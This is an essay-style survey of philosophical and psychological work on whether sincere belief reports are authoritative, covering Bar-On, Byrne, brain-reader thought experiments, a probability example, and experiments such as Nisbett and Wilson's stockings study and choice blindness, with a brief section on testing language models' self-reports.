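We might say that a patient who finally avows her resentment lets it out, and Bar-On takes this way of talking seriously. Older expressivists, inspired by Wittgenstein, held that "I'm in pain" functions like a groan and is likewise neither true nor false. That would explain why nobody contradicts it, but longer sentences containing such statements would then make no sense. In *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On’s Speaking My Mind*, Byrne gives the example "If I'm feeling sick then I'm trying to disguise it", which would have to begin "If yuk" if "I'm feeling sick" amounted to "Yuk!".

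Bar-On's neo-expressivism avoids this by separating the act of avowing from the sentence it produces. As Owens explains in *Speaking My Mind*, a review of her book, the act expresses a state directly, without inner observation, just as a groan does. The sentence is a claim, true or false, that the speaker is in that state. When a child, Jenny, cries "I really want the teddy!", hearers take her to be expressing her desire. They take the sentence to be true because it names the desire she is expressing. Likewise, "I believe it will rain" both expresses the belief and names it. Bar-On adds that a speaker who expresses a belief in this way commits herself to its truth. On her view, this commitment follows from the expression and isn't needed to explain it.

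Byrne thinks that this has "only been moved elsewhere". Jenny can express her desire for the teddy only if she has that desire, so saying that people presume she is expressing it doesn't explain why they presume she has it. He also rejects Bar-On's idea that avowals are secure partly because the speaker skips certain steps. On this idea, a thirsty person doesn't first notice that she feels something and then identify it as thirst, so she can't misidentify it. Byrne's objection is that someone who gives out a telephone number without opening the phone book can't have misread it either, but that gives us no reason to trust the number.

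Bar-On can answer the first objection by appealing to what hearers perceive. We can see that an animal is angry from its bared teeth, without first presuming anything. She thinks that expressive behaviour in general shows a person's state to others, although an avowal does this mostly through the meaning of its words rather than through a face or a tone. She also allows that expressive behaviour can fail to show the person's state. Someone in a dentist's chair may say "Ow!" at the sight of a harmless instrument, and so express pain that is not her own, because she feels none.

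The answer is more convincing for groans than for sentences. Owens points out that a sceptical hearer would say he starts with noises and has to work out what is in the speaker's mind. Tumulty (2010), in *Showing by avowing*, argues that Bar-On needs the idea of showing to explain much, but that extending it to language would bring her close to her rivals, who build first-person authority into what it is to have a mental state. Parrott adds that repressed beliefs often come out in what people say. It therefore isn't clear why "I believe he betrayed me", said by Moran's patient on the couch, should not express the repressed belief it names. If it did, Bar-On would have to treat the report as an avowal.

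The dispute is over how much a theory of authority should explain. Bar-On insists on separating the question of why people treat avowals as authoritative from the question of what makes avowals knowledge. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, agrees, and argues that avowals are authoritative because they display the speaker's states, whether or not she has any special knowledge of them. Critics complain that this leaves ordinary self-knowledge unexplained. Bar-On responds in *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (2023), which she wrote with Crispin Wright, one of her critics. There she also answers new objections from Wright, who prefers a pluralist approach, and argues that pluralism runs into difficulties that neo-expressivism avoids.

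Keeping the questions apart is reasonable if the aim is to understand conversation. But a hearer with other evidence against an avowal wants to know how often people who seem to be expressing a belief really have it, and he can't learn that from an account of why we normally don't ask.

### Following a rule

Byrne's own theory speaks directly to that hearer. He defends it in Byrne and Boyle, in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, a pair of papers in which Matthew Boyle responds to him. Byrne turns Evans's procedure into a rule:

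> If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

Byrne's rule has the same form as "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door." A person follows such a rule when she forms the belief in the second part because she recognises that the first part is true. Nobody can recognise that it is raining without believing that it is raining, so anyone who follows Byrne's rule ends up with a true belief about herself. A man who mistakes the noise of a sprinkler for rain and reasons in the same way will be wrong about the rain but right that he believes it is raining. The doorbell rule can produce a false belief even when the bell has rung, since children sometimes ring doorbells and run away.

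On this view authority is simply reliability, because each of us has a very good method for finding out what we ourselves believe.

Boyle finds the inference "mad". It rains in many places without anyone noticing, so the fact that it is raining is no evidence that a particular person believes it. As Bar-On recounts, Boyle argues that either the speaker draws a crazy conclusion about her mind from the weather, or she relies on what she already knows about her beliefs, in which case the rule doesn't explain that knowledge. Byrne replies that, unlike other bad inferences, this one could not easily lead anyone to a false belief. Barnett, in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, accepts that the inference reliably gives true results but denies that it can be the source of our justification.

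Byrne's reply should satisfy a hearer even if it doesn't satisfy Boyle. Someone who wants to know what the passer-by believes about the bank doesn't mind if her reasoning was odd, provided that it nearly always works. Vidal (2019) raises a more worrying possibility. Vidal argues that a self-deceived person can deliberate, follow the rule, and come to believe that she believes *p* without believing *p*. Byrne could answer that this person never really recognised that *p*, and so never followed the rule. That would save the rule, but a hearer can't tell from her words whether she followed it or only seemed to.

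### What one believes and why

The three theories give a speaker authority about what she believes now, but not about how she came to believe it. Suppose a woman says "I believe the bridge is unsafe because I read the engineer's report." Her judgement about the bridge can settle that she believes it is unsafe, and her words can express that belief. But whether the report caused the belief is a question about her past, which she can't settle by making up her mind or looking harder at the bridge. She may have distrusted the bridge since she saw a frightening film as a girl, and would have thought it unsafe whatever the engineer had written. Similarly, an umpire's call makes a pitch a strike, but it gives her no authority about whether the crowd's shouting influenced her.

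Her "because" can also mean that she is offering the report as a reason to think the bridge is unsafe. Moran distinguishes the reasons people take to justify a belief from the reasons that explain why they have it. If she is only saying that the report supports her conclusion, she is avowing another present belief, and she has the usual authority about it. People who ask "Why do you think that?" often want both the justification and the explanation, so they can easily take a sincere justification as an accurate account of how the belief came about.

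Psychologists have found that people often misreport the causes of their choices. These findings don't conflict with the authority of avowals if that authority never extended to causes. Parrott suggests that even evidence that people are poor judges of their own attitudes wouldn't threaten our practice of deferring to them, because the practice doesn't depend on how well they observe themselves. This seems to understate the threat, because if a person's present belief often differed from the one she avowed, her avowals would often be false, whatever our reason for deferring to them.

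The limit to the present is quite strict. Winokur observes that statements about one's past states depend on memory and can be wrong when memory is, except perhaps for states like the desire for tea one had just before the first sip. Asking oneself whether *p* is true can also create a belief instead of revealing an old one, as with the passer-by who had never thought about the bank. In *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, Gertler (2011) takes this possibility as one reason to deny that transparency explains our privileged access to our beliefs.

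### What a model would have to be like

These theories were meant for people, but each suggests what to look for when a language model produces "I believe *p*". For the words to commit the model to *p*, something in the model would have to respond to reasons in the way Parrott describes. It would have to rely on *p* when answering other questions, and stop treating *p* as true when given good evidence against it. A researcher could test this by presenting sound counter-evidence in some conversations and merely insisting that *p* is false in others. A model that dropped *p* equally readily in both cases, or never dropped it, would not be committed to *p*.

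It doesn't matter much that the model's developers shaped its opinions by training. Moran concedes to Heal that other forces largely shape our opinions too, and requires only that a belief can now change in response to reasons. A bigger problem is that a model's statement becomes part of the text it continues. After "I believe *p*", it may write things that agree with *p* merely because consistent text is more probable. The researcher could delete the statement from the conversation and see whether the model still relies on *p*.

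A model's words would express a belief only if the model had the state they name and that state produced the words. Researchers can investigate the second condition by altering the model's activations. Bar-On also requires an intentional act, and whether models have intentions is disputed. Even if a model met all these conditions, hearers would have less reason to presume that it did than they have with a person. Children cry and reach for things before they can say what they want, and Parrott discusses the idea that their avowals gradually replace this behaviour. A model learned the sentences without any such earlier behaviour for them to replace.

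Byrne's rule requires the least of a model. A model asked "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" could treat this exactly like the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and put "I believe" in front of its answer. If it has beliefs and its answers reflect them, it will describe those beliefs correctly even without a mechanism for observing its own activations. So correct self-reports of this kind are not evidence that a model can observe its internal states, and the lack of such a mechanism would not be evidence that the reports are false.

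But Byrne's guarantee holds only for someone who believes the premise. If a model writes that Canberra is the capital because a user has asked it to play a geography teacher, then "I believe that Canberra is the capital" is no better evidence of belief than the plain statement. Agreement between the two is therefore easy to get and shows little, though disagreement might show more. A model trained by its developers to deny having beliefs could tell a user that Canberra is the capital and then add that it doesn't believe this or anything else, which is close to Moore's absurd sentence. We would suspect that the denial came from training in how to describe itself, since thinking about Canberra could not have produced it. Thinking about Canberra also wouldn't tell the model how it had arrived at its answer.

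## A brain reader contradicts a sincere report: what can be blamed

Moran's patient accepted her analyst's account of what she believed. Many people would reject such an account, and an analyst who can only go by what they say and do may find it hard to persuade them. Philosophers have therefore imagined stronger evidence, from a machine that scans a person's brain and displays what she feels or believes. In "The Compleat Autocerebroscopist" (1966), the psychologist Paul Meehl wrote about the autocerebroscope, which lets a person watch the readings of her own brain. In the dialogue *An Epistemological Nightmare*, an experimenter uses a similar machine to tell another man that a book does not seem red to him. According to *Brainreading of perceptual experiences*, brain imaging has since made the thought experiment real, at least for what people see. No machine can yet do this for beliefs in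 general.

Suppose someone has built a brain reader with an excellent record. A researcher asks a woman whose son is on trial for theft whether he did it. "I believe he's innocent," she says, and everyone who knows her thinks she means it. The device indicates that she doesn't believe it.

If reports of belief were incorrigible, the device's record would make no difference. But a single possible case in which someone had good reason to overrule a sincere report would refute that view. Most philosophers who discussed these machines around 1970 looked for such a case among reports of pain and other sensations, which are the hardest to doubt. If a machine's record could justify overruling those reports, it could presumably justify overruling the mother's too.

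### Armstrong's case against incorrigibility

In 1962 Kurt Baier argued that if materialism is true, people can be wrong about whether they are in pain. Many philosophers at the time thought such mistakes impossible, but David Armstrong and other materialists accepted Baier's conclusion, as Bogardus (2011) recounts in *What certainty teaches*. Today hardly any philosopher thinks that introspection is infallible.

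Armstrong's main argument is that a pain is distinct from a person's awareness of it, just as a scanner is distinct from what it scans. Following Hume, he held that if two things are distinct, we can conceive of either existing without the other. A person could therefore believe that she is in pain when she isn't. Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, replies that distinct things can still depend on each other logically. A husband and his wife are two people, but nobody can be a husband without a spouse. This shows that Armstrong's argument is incomplete. Still, we can easily explain why a husband needs a spouse, and anyone who thinks that believing one is in pain requires being in pain needs to give a similar explanation.

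Bogardus describes how the error might come about. In a simple model of introspection, a brain mechanism detects what a person is experiencing and produces a matching belief, such as "I am in pain". A neurosurgeon could make the mechanism produce "I am not in pain" instead, and a patient who found out would have good reason to doubt that belief. Bogardus uses the example to argue against materialism. He is certain that he is not in fierce pain, and he finds it more credible that people have no parts than that evidence about a faulty part could undermine this certainty. Few people are as certain of what they believe about a trial, so denying that people have parts is a much less attractive response in the mother's case.

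Armstrong also pointed out that saying "I am in pain now" takes time. By the end of the sentence, the speaker has to remember how she felt at the beginning, and memory can fail. Jackson answers that the thesis is about propositions, which take no time, and not about the sentences people utter. This may protect her belief at a given instant, but her hearers have only the sentence to go on, and a failure of memory can still make it wrong.

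In another of Armstrong's examples, a man says sincerely that his hand hurts, wrings it briefly, and then behaves as if it were fine. Armstrong suggests that the man may only think he is in pain. *The Limits of Self-Knowledge* (1974) criticizes the example as sketchy, and the pain might just have stopped. Evidence from the brain would be better, because researchers could collect it while he was speaking.

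Philosophers call the argument from such evidence the EEG argument, as Gregory Sheridan did in the title of his paper "The Electroencephalogram Argument Against Incorrigibility". An electroencephalogram, or EEG, is a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp. Gordon Cohen (1973), in *Mind-Body Identity, Incorrigibility and Conceptual Revision*, sets the argument out roughly as follows:

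1. At present nobody has an accepted procedure for overruling a person's honest report of her current sensations.
2. This is only because science has not advanced far enough.
3. Physiologists could one day establish a theory that matches each kind of sensation with a kind of brain process.
4. If an honest report then conflicted with an EEG reading, it would be rational to overrule the report, provided that such conflicts were rare.

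Cohen suggests that we could blame the theory instead. If a piece of metal had every known property of copper except that it conducted electricity badly, we could reasonably treat it as an exception to the law that copper conducts well. A defender of the EEG argument may object that we should not abandon a theory that explains so much because of a single report. Cohen replies that we wouldn't have to, since only one of the theory's many correlations would be wrong, perhaps because the speaker has a feeling that closely resembles pain and that nobody else has ever had. Scientists would then look for something that set this case apart. If they found nothing, they could keep using the theory while admitting the evidence against it.

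Jackson defends the stronger claim that people are infallible about their pains. He accepts that scientists might find one brain state that always goes with believing one is in pain and another that always goes with being in pain, and then observe the first state without the second. To show that this wouldn't refute him, he imagines a mathematician who has never been wrong about what is a theorem. The mathematician says that one statement is a theorem and that another isn't, although the second follows from the first. We would have strong evidence for the first statement and against the second, yet it would be impossible for the first to be true and the second false.

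This reply is correct, but it does little to support the speaker's report. We would know that the mathematician had made a mistake somewhere and would have to decide which assertion to give up. Similarly, if the stronger evidence were that a woman is not in pain, Jackson would have to conclude that she doesn't believe she is in pain either. Her statement "I am in pain" would still be false, and we would have to suppose that she was insincere or had misunderstood the words, since on Jackson's view she cannot have been mistaken about the pain.

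### Trusting some reports in order to overrule another

Harold Morick objected that scientists could build such a theory only by believing what people report. To find out which brain process goes with pain, they have to rely on people to say when they are in pain. They can therefore overrule one person's report only if they have relied on reports from enough other competent speakers in the same circumstances. Morick concluded that we can deny ultimate authority to one sincere report only by granting it to others.

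Morick is probably right about how the scientists would have to begin. But they would need to assume only that most of the reports were true, not that each was beyond correction. A historian who concludes from twenty diaries that a battle took place on a Tuesday can reject another that puts it on a Wednesday, even though all his evidence comes from diaries. *The Limits of Self-Knowledge* also considers Morick's claim too strong. His argument better supports first-person authority, because the scientists would have to presume that most sincere reports are true to get started.

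Rorty thought that reports were incorrigible because there was no accepted procedure for overruling them, and that science could end this by supplying one that people adopted. He compared talk about sensations with talk about demons, which people gave up when they learned to explain the same things by germs and hallucinations. On this view, the first person whose report was overruled using a brain scanner would not have been wrong to claim the final say a century earlier, because there was no accepted way to overrule her then.

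Rorty also suggested that we could always explain the conflict by saying that the speaker didn't know how to use the word "pain". Cohen objects that some people have used the word correctly for years, and that a single conflict with an EEG is no reason to think they don't understand it. Cohen is surely right. Rorty's explanation is always available, but it would often be a bad one.

For beliefs, a procedure of the kind Rorty had in mind already exists. Tortoreto notes that Rorty thought people's later behaviour can give us enough evidence to overrule what they said they believed. If the mother goes home and searches her son's room for the stolen money, her friends may reasonably doubt that she believed he was innocent. A brain reader would add a new kind of evidence for correcting such reports. It would make the most difference for fleeting beliefs that don't affect behaviour, which Rorty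 considered closest to incorrigible.

Tortoreto argues that reports would remain incorrigible even if two people had direct access to the same sensation, as the conjoined Hogan twins reportedly do, because there would still be no procedure for correcting either of them. That seems true as long as they agree. If they described one shared sensation in incompatible ways, at least one of them would be wrong, and a brain reader with a good record might help decide which.

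### Nine assumptions

All five assumptions behind a self-report must hold for the mother's statement to show that she believes her son is innocent, and any of them could fail here. She may take "innocent" to mean that he is a good boy at heart (assumption 1, understanding). She may be lying to protect him (assumption 2, sincerity). She may have concluded long ago that he did it but be unable to admit this to herself (assumption 3, access). She may have told the neighbours that he is innocent so often that she now says it automatically, whatever she thinks (assumption 4, no other cause). Or she may waver, so that she believed he was innocent when she spoke but not a minute later, when the device took its reading (assumption 5, one stable subject).

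Whoever relies on the device needs at least four more assumptions:

6. The device is working properly and is connected to the right person.
7. The brain activity it detects goes with believing something, and not merely with something that often accompanies belief, such as feeling confident or being ready to say "yes".
8. It identifies the right content. The mother may believe that her son took the money but also that it was his to take, and a device that detects only the first of these beliefs could make her look as if she thought him guilty of theft.
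9. What researchers learned by testing the device on other people and other beliefs also holds for her and for this belief.

The conflict then has a simple logical form:

If she says it and assumptions 1 to 5 hold, she believes it. If the device reads "no" and assumptions 6 to 9 hold, she does not believe it. She says it and the device reads "no", so at least one of the nine assumptions is false.

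This conclusion leaves open whether she believes her son is innocent. A report can't prove a belief by itself, because someone can always question one of the first five assumptions. The other four are always open to question too, so a brain reader can't refute a report by itself either. People who use the Quine-Duhem thesis to defend self-reports against brain science have to accept that it also defends brain science against self-reports.

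Assumption 7 is more demanding on some theories of belief than on others. If beliefs are stored representations, there may be a particular kind of brain state that the device could detect. For a dispositionalist, believing that one's son is innocent involves being disposed to sleep soundly before the verdict, to be angry with the police and much else, and there may be no single pattern of brain activity behind all these dispositions. If the mother had them all, a dispositionalist would say that she believed her son was innocent and that the device must be detecting something other than belief.

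The argument also rests on the assumption that the mother either believes it or doesn't. A. J. Ayer argued that a person can be unsure which of two lines looks longer to him, and so could presumably be wrong about it. Jackson answers that perhaps neither looks longer and they don't look equal either, just as a speckled hen can look as if it has more than ten speckles without looking as if it has any definite number. The mother's belief may be indefinite in a similar way. A device that can display only "yes" or "no" could not show this, and neither could a question that allows only those answers.

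### Checking the device against earlier reports

Researchers can support assumptions 7 and 9 by calibrating the device against cases in which they think they know the answer. At first they would mostly have to learn those answers by asking people. The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard has argued that methods that depend on subjective reports in this way can't override the reports or become more accurate than they are.

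Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, answers that thermometers had the same problem. People's first evidence about temperature was how hot things felt, and they would have rejected an instrument that gave ice a higher reading than fire. But scientists soon found ways to improve thermometers that didn't require anyone to feel temperature more finely. They could check them against boiling water, whose temperature they had good reason to think was constant. They could also correct for the expansion of the glass by measuring it between a very low and a very high temperature and working out the values in between. So a man who comes in from the snow and finds lukewarm water hot can believe the thermometer over his hand, even though people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how things felt.

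Pauen thinks that researchers can study experience in much the same way if they know what caused it. Frässle and colleagues (2014) used binocular rivalry, in which a person who is shown a different picture in each eye sees first one and then the other. When the pictures move in opposite directions, the eyes follow whichever one the person is seeing. To test whether these eye movements revealed the switches better than the person's own reports did, the researchers showed the same picture to both eyes and changed it themselves, so that they knew when each switch happened. The eye movements were more accurate than the reports.

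He also imagines a scanner that distinguishes six levels of pain, while people can tell apart only weak, medium and strong. If researchers apply six temperatures to the skin, and the scanner's level rises with each one while the average of people's reports rises too, Pauen thinks we should conclude that the scanner detects differences in pain that individuals fail to report. That conclusion is reasonable, but Duhem's problem remains, because the scanner might be detecting differences in nerve signals that don't affect how the pain feels.

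The same doubt arises in a real experiment, in which Ma and colleagues (2016) gave people citalopram, a drug that can act as a painkiller, and applied painful heat. A brain-scan measure called the Neurologic Pain Signature showed a statistically significant reduction in pain, while people's reports showed only a trend in that direction. Pauen sees this as a sign that the scan may be slightly more sensitive to pain than the reports are. But the drug could also have changed the brain activity that the scan measures more than it changed the pain. Pauen presents his examples only as proofs of principle, and they do show that a method can begin with reports and still give researchers grounds to correct them.

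To do the same for belief, researchers would need an equivalent of boiling water, and for simple beliefs they could probably find one. If people watch someone put a ball in the left-hand box, nearly all of them will believe it is there, and researchers can confirm this by offering money to anyone who picks the box with the ball. They can then ask half of the people to lie. If the device still shows that the liars believe the ball is in the left-hand box, it is not just detecting what they are about to say. It does no harm here that the researchers began with reports, because they also have independent evidence of what people believe, and the occasional false report is unlikely to follow a pattern that the device could learn.

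The circularity is harmful when the reports used for calibration share the error the device is supposed to detect. Suppose that many parents of accused children sincerely say "I believe she's innocent" but don't believe it, and that researchers calibrate the device by counting them all as believers. The device will then read "yes" for self-deceived parents, and the researchers will take its agreement with the reports as proof of its accuracy. Testing more parents won't help if their reports contain the same error. Researchers could avoid this by calibrating only on beliefs about balls and boxes, but then they would have to assume that a parent's belief about their child looks the same in the brain as a belief about a ball, which is a particularly doubtful form of assumption 9. Tools that read the activations of language models raise the same two difficulties.

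### Possible revisions and reasonable ones

A determined defender of the mother could keep blaming the device after any number of tests. Quine seemed to allow this when he wrote that people can hold on to any statement "come what may". Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, lists the ways Quine thought they could do this. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and learns there are none, could keep his belief by using "Elm Street" to mean Oak Street, which has some. He could also change the laws of logic, dismiss what he saw by "pleading hallucination", or give up some other assumption that led him to expect a different observation.

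Laudan answers that these moves are logically possible but that Quine never shows they are reasonable. The man who renames the street keeps his sentence but gives up what he used to mean by it. Dropping an assumption can remove a contradiction, but a belief needs more than consistency with the evidence. The assumption probably helped to explain other things, and the man can no longer explain them unless he finds a replacement. If consistency were enough, Laudan thinks, Quine's early argument would make it as reasonable to believe in fairies at the bottom of the garden as not to. Verhaegh reads Quine more modestly, as making a point only about logic, and on that reading Quine would not have to accept that conclusion.

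The mother's defender has the same trouble if he says that the device was broken. He should then expect it to go wrong with other people and other questions too, or else explain why it failed only this once. Likewise, if the device's defender says that the mother is deceiving herself, he should be able to say what she is hiding from herself and why, and to point to other signs of it.

Duhem thought some revisions were better than others and, as Gillies explains, held that scientists must use good sense where logic leaves a choice open. His example was the dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. Jean-Baptiste Biot kept defending the particle theory by changing one auxiliary assumption after another. Then Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted, and Biot gave up. Duhem said that logic did not compel Biot to give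 up, but that he would have lacked good sense if he had resisted any longer.

Good sense is not much of a method, though, and people who are sure they have it can be wrong. In 1915 Duhem dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity as an aberration and blamed it on the poor judgement of German scientists. It would be better to have a way of settling such questions that does not depend on whose judgement we trust.

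People can often find out which assumption to blame, because they can test the auxiliary assumptions separately. A technician can check assumption 6 by asking the mother her own name and what day it is, and seeing whether the device reads those beliefs correctly. He can also try a second device that works on a different principle. A friend can ask her what she means by "innocent", or talk to her in private after the trial, when she has no reason to protect her son. Her family can see whether she spends her savings on finding the real thief. Each test relies on assumptions of its own, so the Quine-Duhem thesis applies to it too. But the tests rely on different assumptions, and it would be a strange coincidence if these all failed in a way that led to the same wrong answer.

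Pauen gives a real example in which this kind of evidence defeats a sincere report. Patients with Anton's syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, insist that they can see, but doctors conclude that they are blind. When a psychiatrist asks for a handshake and holds out his left hand, they hold out their right. They say that he is wearing a tie when he isn't, or that the room has a window when it has none. They have severe damage to the parts of the brain that process vision. They describe what anyone would expect to find in an examination room, which suggests that they are confabulating, or making up a false account without being aware of it. Someone could suggest instead that they are hallucinating, but Pauen replies that researchers could look for signs of that in the brain.

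In other cases the report is the better evidence. People with severe wounds, in combat for example, sometimes say they feel no pain. They are probably right, because under great stress, mechanisms in the spinal cord can stop pain signals from reaching the brain. A doctor who looked only at the injury might not believe them. In both kinds of case, we can explain how the misleading evidence came about, and independent evidence supports the explanation.

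Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Cohen and Dennett on Reportability*, draws the same lesson from an imaginary argument between a patient and two scientists, which he takes from Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett. The scientists tell the patient that he is conscious of the redness of an apple because they detect certain activity in the colour areas of his brain. The patient protests that the apple looks grey to him. Schwitzgebel thinks readers are supposed to find the scientists' insistence absurd, and he compares it with a case in which a man says he sees only an empty table, while scientists in another room tell him they have put an apple on it and are watching it through several cameras. Whom we should believe would depend on the details. If the man had received a hypnotic suggestion, or if the scientists were keeping the apple in the blind spot of his one open eye, we might have excellent reason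 to believe the scientists. Schwitzgebel thinks a dispute about the man's experience would, in principle, be the same, and would depend on how reliable the instruments were and whether there was a plausible explanation of his error.

The two disputes differ in that we can check cameras against apples without asking anyone what they experience, whereas scientists need reports to find out which brain activity goes with seeing red. That makes the scanner harder to trust, but the patients with Anton's syndrome show that we can still correct a report.

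Cohen and Dennett replied that they had never meant to treat a person's words as the final test of consciousness. They accept that people often overestimate how much they know about their own experience. They were objecting to the idea that someone could have a conscious experience he could not report, remember or use in making any decision, and they asked what would distinguish it from unconscious brain activity. Similarly, if the state the device looks for makes no difference to what the mother says, plans or feels, we have little reason to call it a belief, and its absence is no evidence about whether she believes her son.

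### An example with numbers

Probabilities can show how much these details matter. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that, before anyone questions the mother or scans her brain, she is as likely to believe in her son's innocence as not, so that the odds are 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 95 percent of mothers who believed it would say so, and only 5 percent of mothers who didn't, then her statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Suppose also that the device reads "no" for 10 percent of people who have a belief and for 90 percent of people who lack it. A "no" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. To combine the evidence, we multiply the odds by both ratios:

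> 1 × 19 × 1/9 ≈ 2.11

Odds of 2.11 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.11/3.11, or about 0.68. Her statement alone would have given a probability of 0.95. The device's reading has weakened the case that she believes it, but she probably still does.

Now suppose that nearly every mother would say it, 95 percent of those who believed it and 90 percent of those who didn't. Her statement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability that she believes it falls to about 0.105. Her words are the same and the device is no better than before, but what she says now depends much less on what she believes, because she is more likely to be insincere or speaking out of habit or hope.

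The starting odds also matter. If her friends had good reason to put them at 9 to 1 in favour of her believing it, the first calculation would give 0.95 instead of 0.68. A report with a likelihood ratio of 19 is still far from incorrigible. Two "no" readings from independent devices, each as good as the first, would reduce the probability from 0.95 to about 0.19. Her statement could withstand any number of such readings only if its likelihood ratio were infinite, which would mean that no mother ever said it without believing it.

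Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the report and the reading are independent given what she believes. Among mothers who don't believe their son is innocent, the device has to read "no" just as often for those who say they believe it as for those who don't say so. The same has to be true among mothers who do believe it.

A device calibrated on reports could easily fail to meet this condition. Suppose it partly detects readiness to say "I believe he's innocent". It will then often read "yes" for mothers who say this without believing it. If it reads "no" for only 20 percent of them, and for 10 percent of the believers who say it, a "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.20, or 1/2. With the original ratio of 19 for her statement, the probability that she believes it is then about 0.90, rather than 0.68. The device could still read "no" for 90 percent of all the mothers who lack the belief,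 because in the original example most of them don't say that they have it. So it could have an excellent overall record but be poor evidence against someone who has just reported the belief.

Dependence can also lower the probability that the person holds the belief. If the device misses beliefs mainly in people who are too distracted to report them, it will seldom read "no" for a believer who says "yes". If it does so 6 percent of the time instead of 10, and the other original figures stay the same, the probability is about 0.56. To find out which figures are right, researchers would have to test the device on people who sincerely report a belief they don't have, and they could not identify those people by asking them.

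## People explain choices they did not make: experiments on false self-reports

Psychologists can detect a sincere but false report if they control the facts it is about. A researcher who arranges what will influence someone's choice, or secretly swaps the thing they chose, knows something about the choice that the person doesn't. In such experiments people have been wrong about what caused a choice, about which choice they made, and perhaps about an attitude they held while they were speaking, though only the last kind of error would make an avowal false.

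### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe the best-known example in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident while trying to influence people with scent. They found a similar effect among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns.

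A shopper who praised the weave of the right-hand pair was wrong about why she preferred it and about its being better than the others. But if she said "I think this pair is the best", she was probably reporting her belief correctly.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. The weave of a pair of stockings is a more plausible reason for liking them than their place on a table. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, outsiders should be able to give the same explanations without having made the choice. A language model that has read many human explanations could likewise produce a plausible but false account of its own reasoning.

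Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They asked women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor, and varied five facts in it, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would affect them. The readers' accounts of what affected their ratings of her intelligence matched the real effects almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.94), but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). The readers' accounts of what affected how much they liked her were negatively correlated with the real effects (−0.31), and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct explanation is no evidence of introspection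 unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Some of the explanations may also have been correct. In another study, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. About half the students who gave those answers would therefore have given them anyway, and one who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may have been right. Critics also objected to some of the statistical tests. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found evidence that the readers did have some access to what had influenced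 them.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss reports of attitudes. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, which often changes what people think. The students' opinions shifted, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students described their new opinions. They were wrong about their past attitude and, as far as anyone could tell, right about their present one. An experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray casts more doubt on avowals. They played people who feared snakes a recorded heartbeat, supposedly the listener's own, that stayed steady whenever a picture of a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others did, but did not report less fear. They may have misreported their fear, or they may have been as afraid as before but thought they could cope with it.

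### A shovel for the chicken shed

Some striking false explanations come from a few patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. Each half then sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He knew which pictures he had pointed to, but the half of his brain that answered had never seen the snow, and he misreported why he had chosen the shovel.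 The case shows how readily a person can fill a gap in his knowledge without noticing it, but it can't show how often people with intact brains have such gaps. It also gives a reason to doubt assumption 5, that the one who speaks is the one whose state is in question.

### The wrong photograph

*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that Nisbett and Wilson's article had become one of the most cited in research on consciousness, but that nobody was continuing its experiments. One difficulty was that most of the evidence came from comparing groups, so a researcher could tell that position had affected the shoppers but not which ones.

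Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that a particular person's explanation was false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 cases, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 of these trials, or 13 percent. Even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, people detected at most 26 percent of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 percent said afterwards that they would have noticed if anyone had tried such a swap.

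Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Some people who had chosen a photograph of a blonde woman were handed one of a dark-haired woman instead, and said they had chosen her for her dark hair. They were wrong about which face they had chosen, and therefore about why. It is less clear whether they were wrong about their present attitude. Someone who looks at the photograph in his hand and says he likes the woman's dark hair may be telling the truth, even though he preferred the other woman a few seconds earlier.

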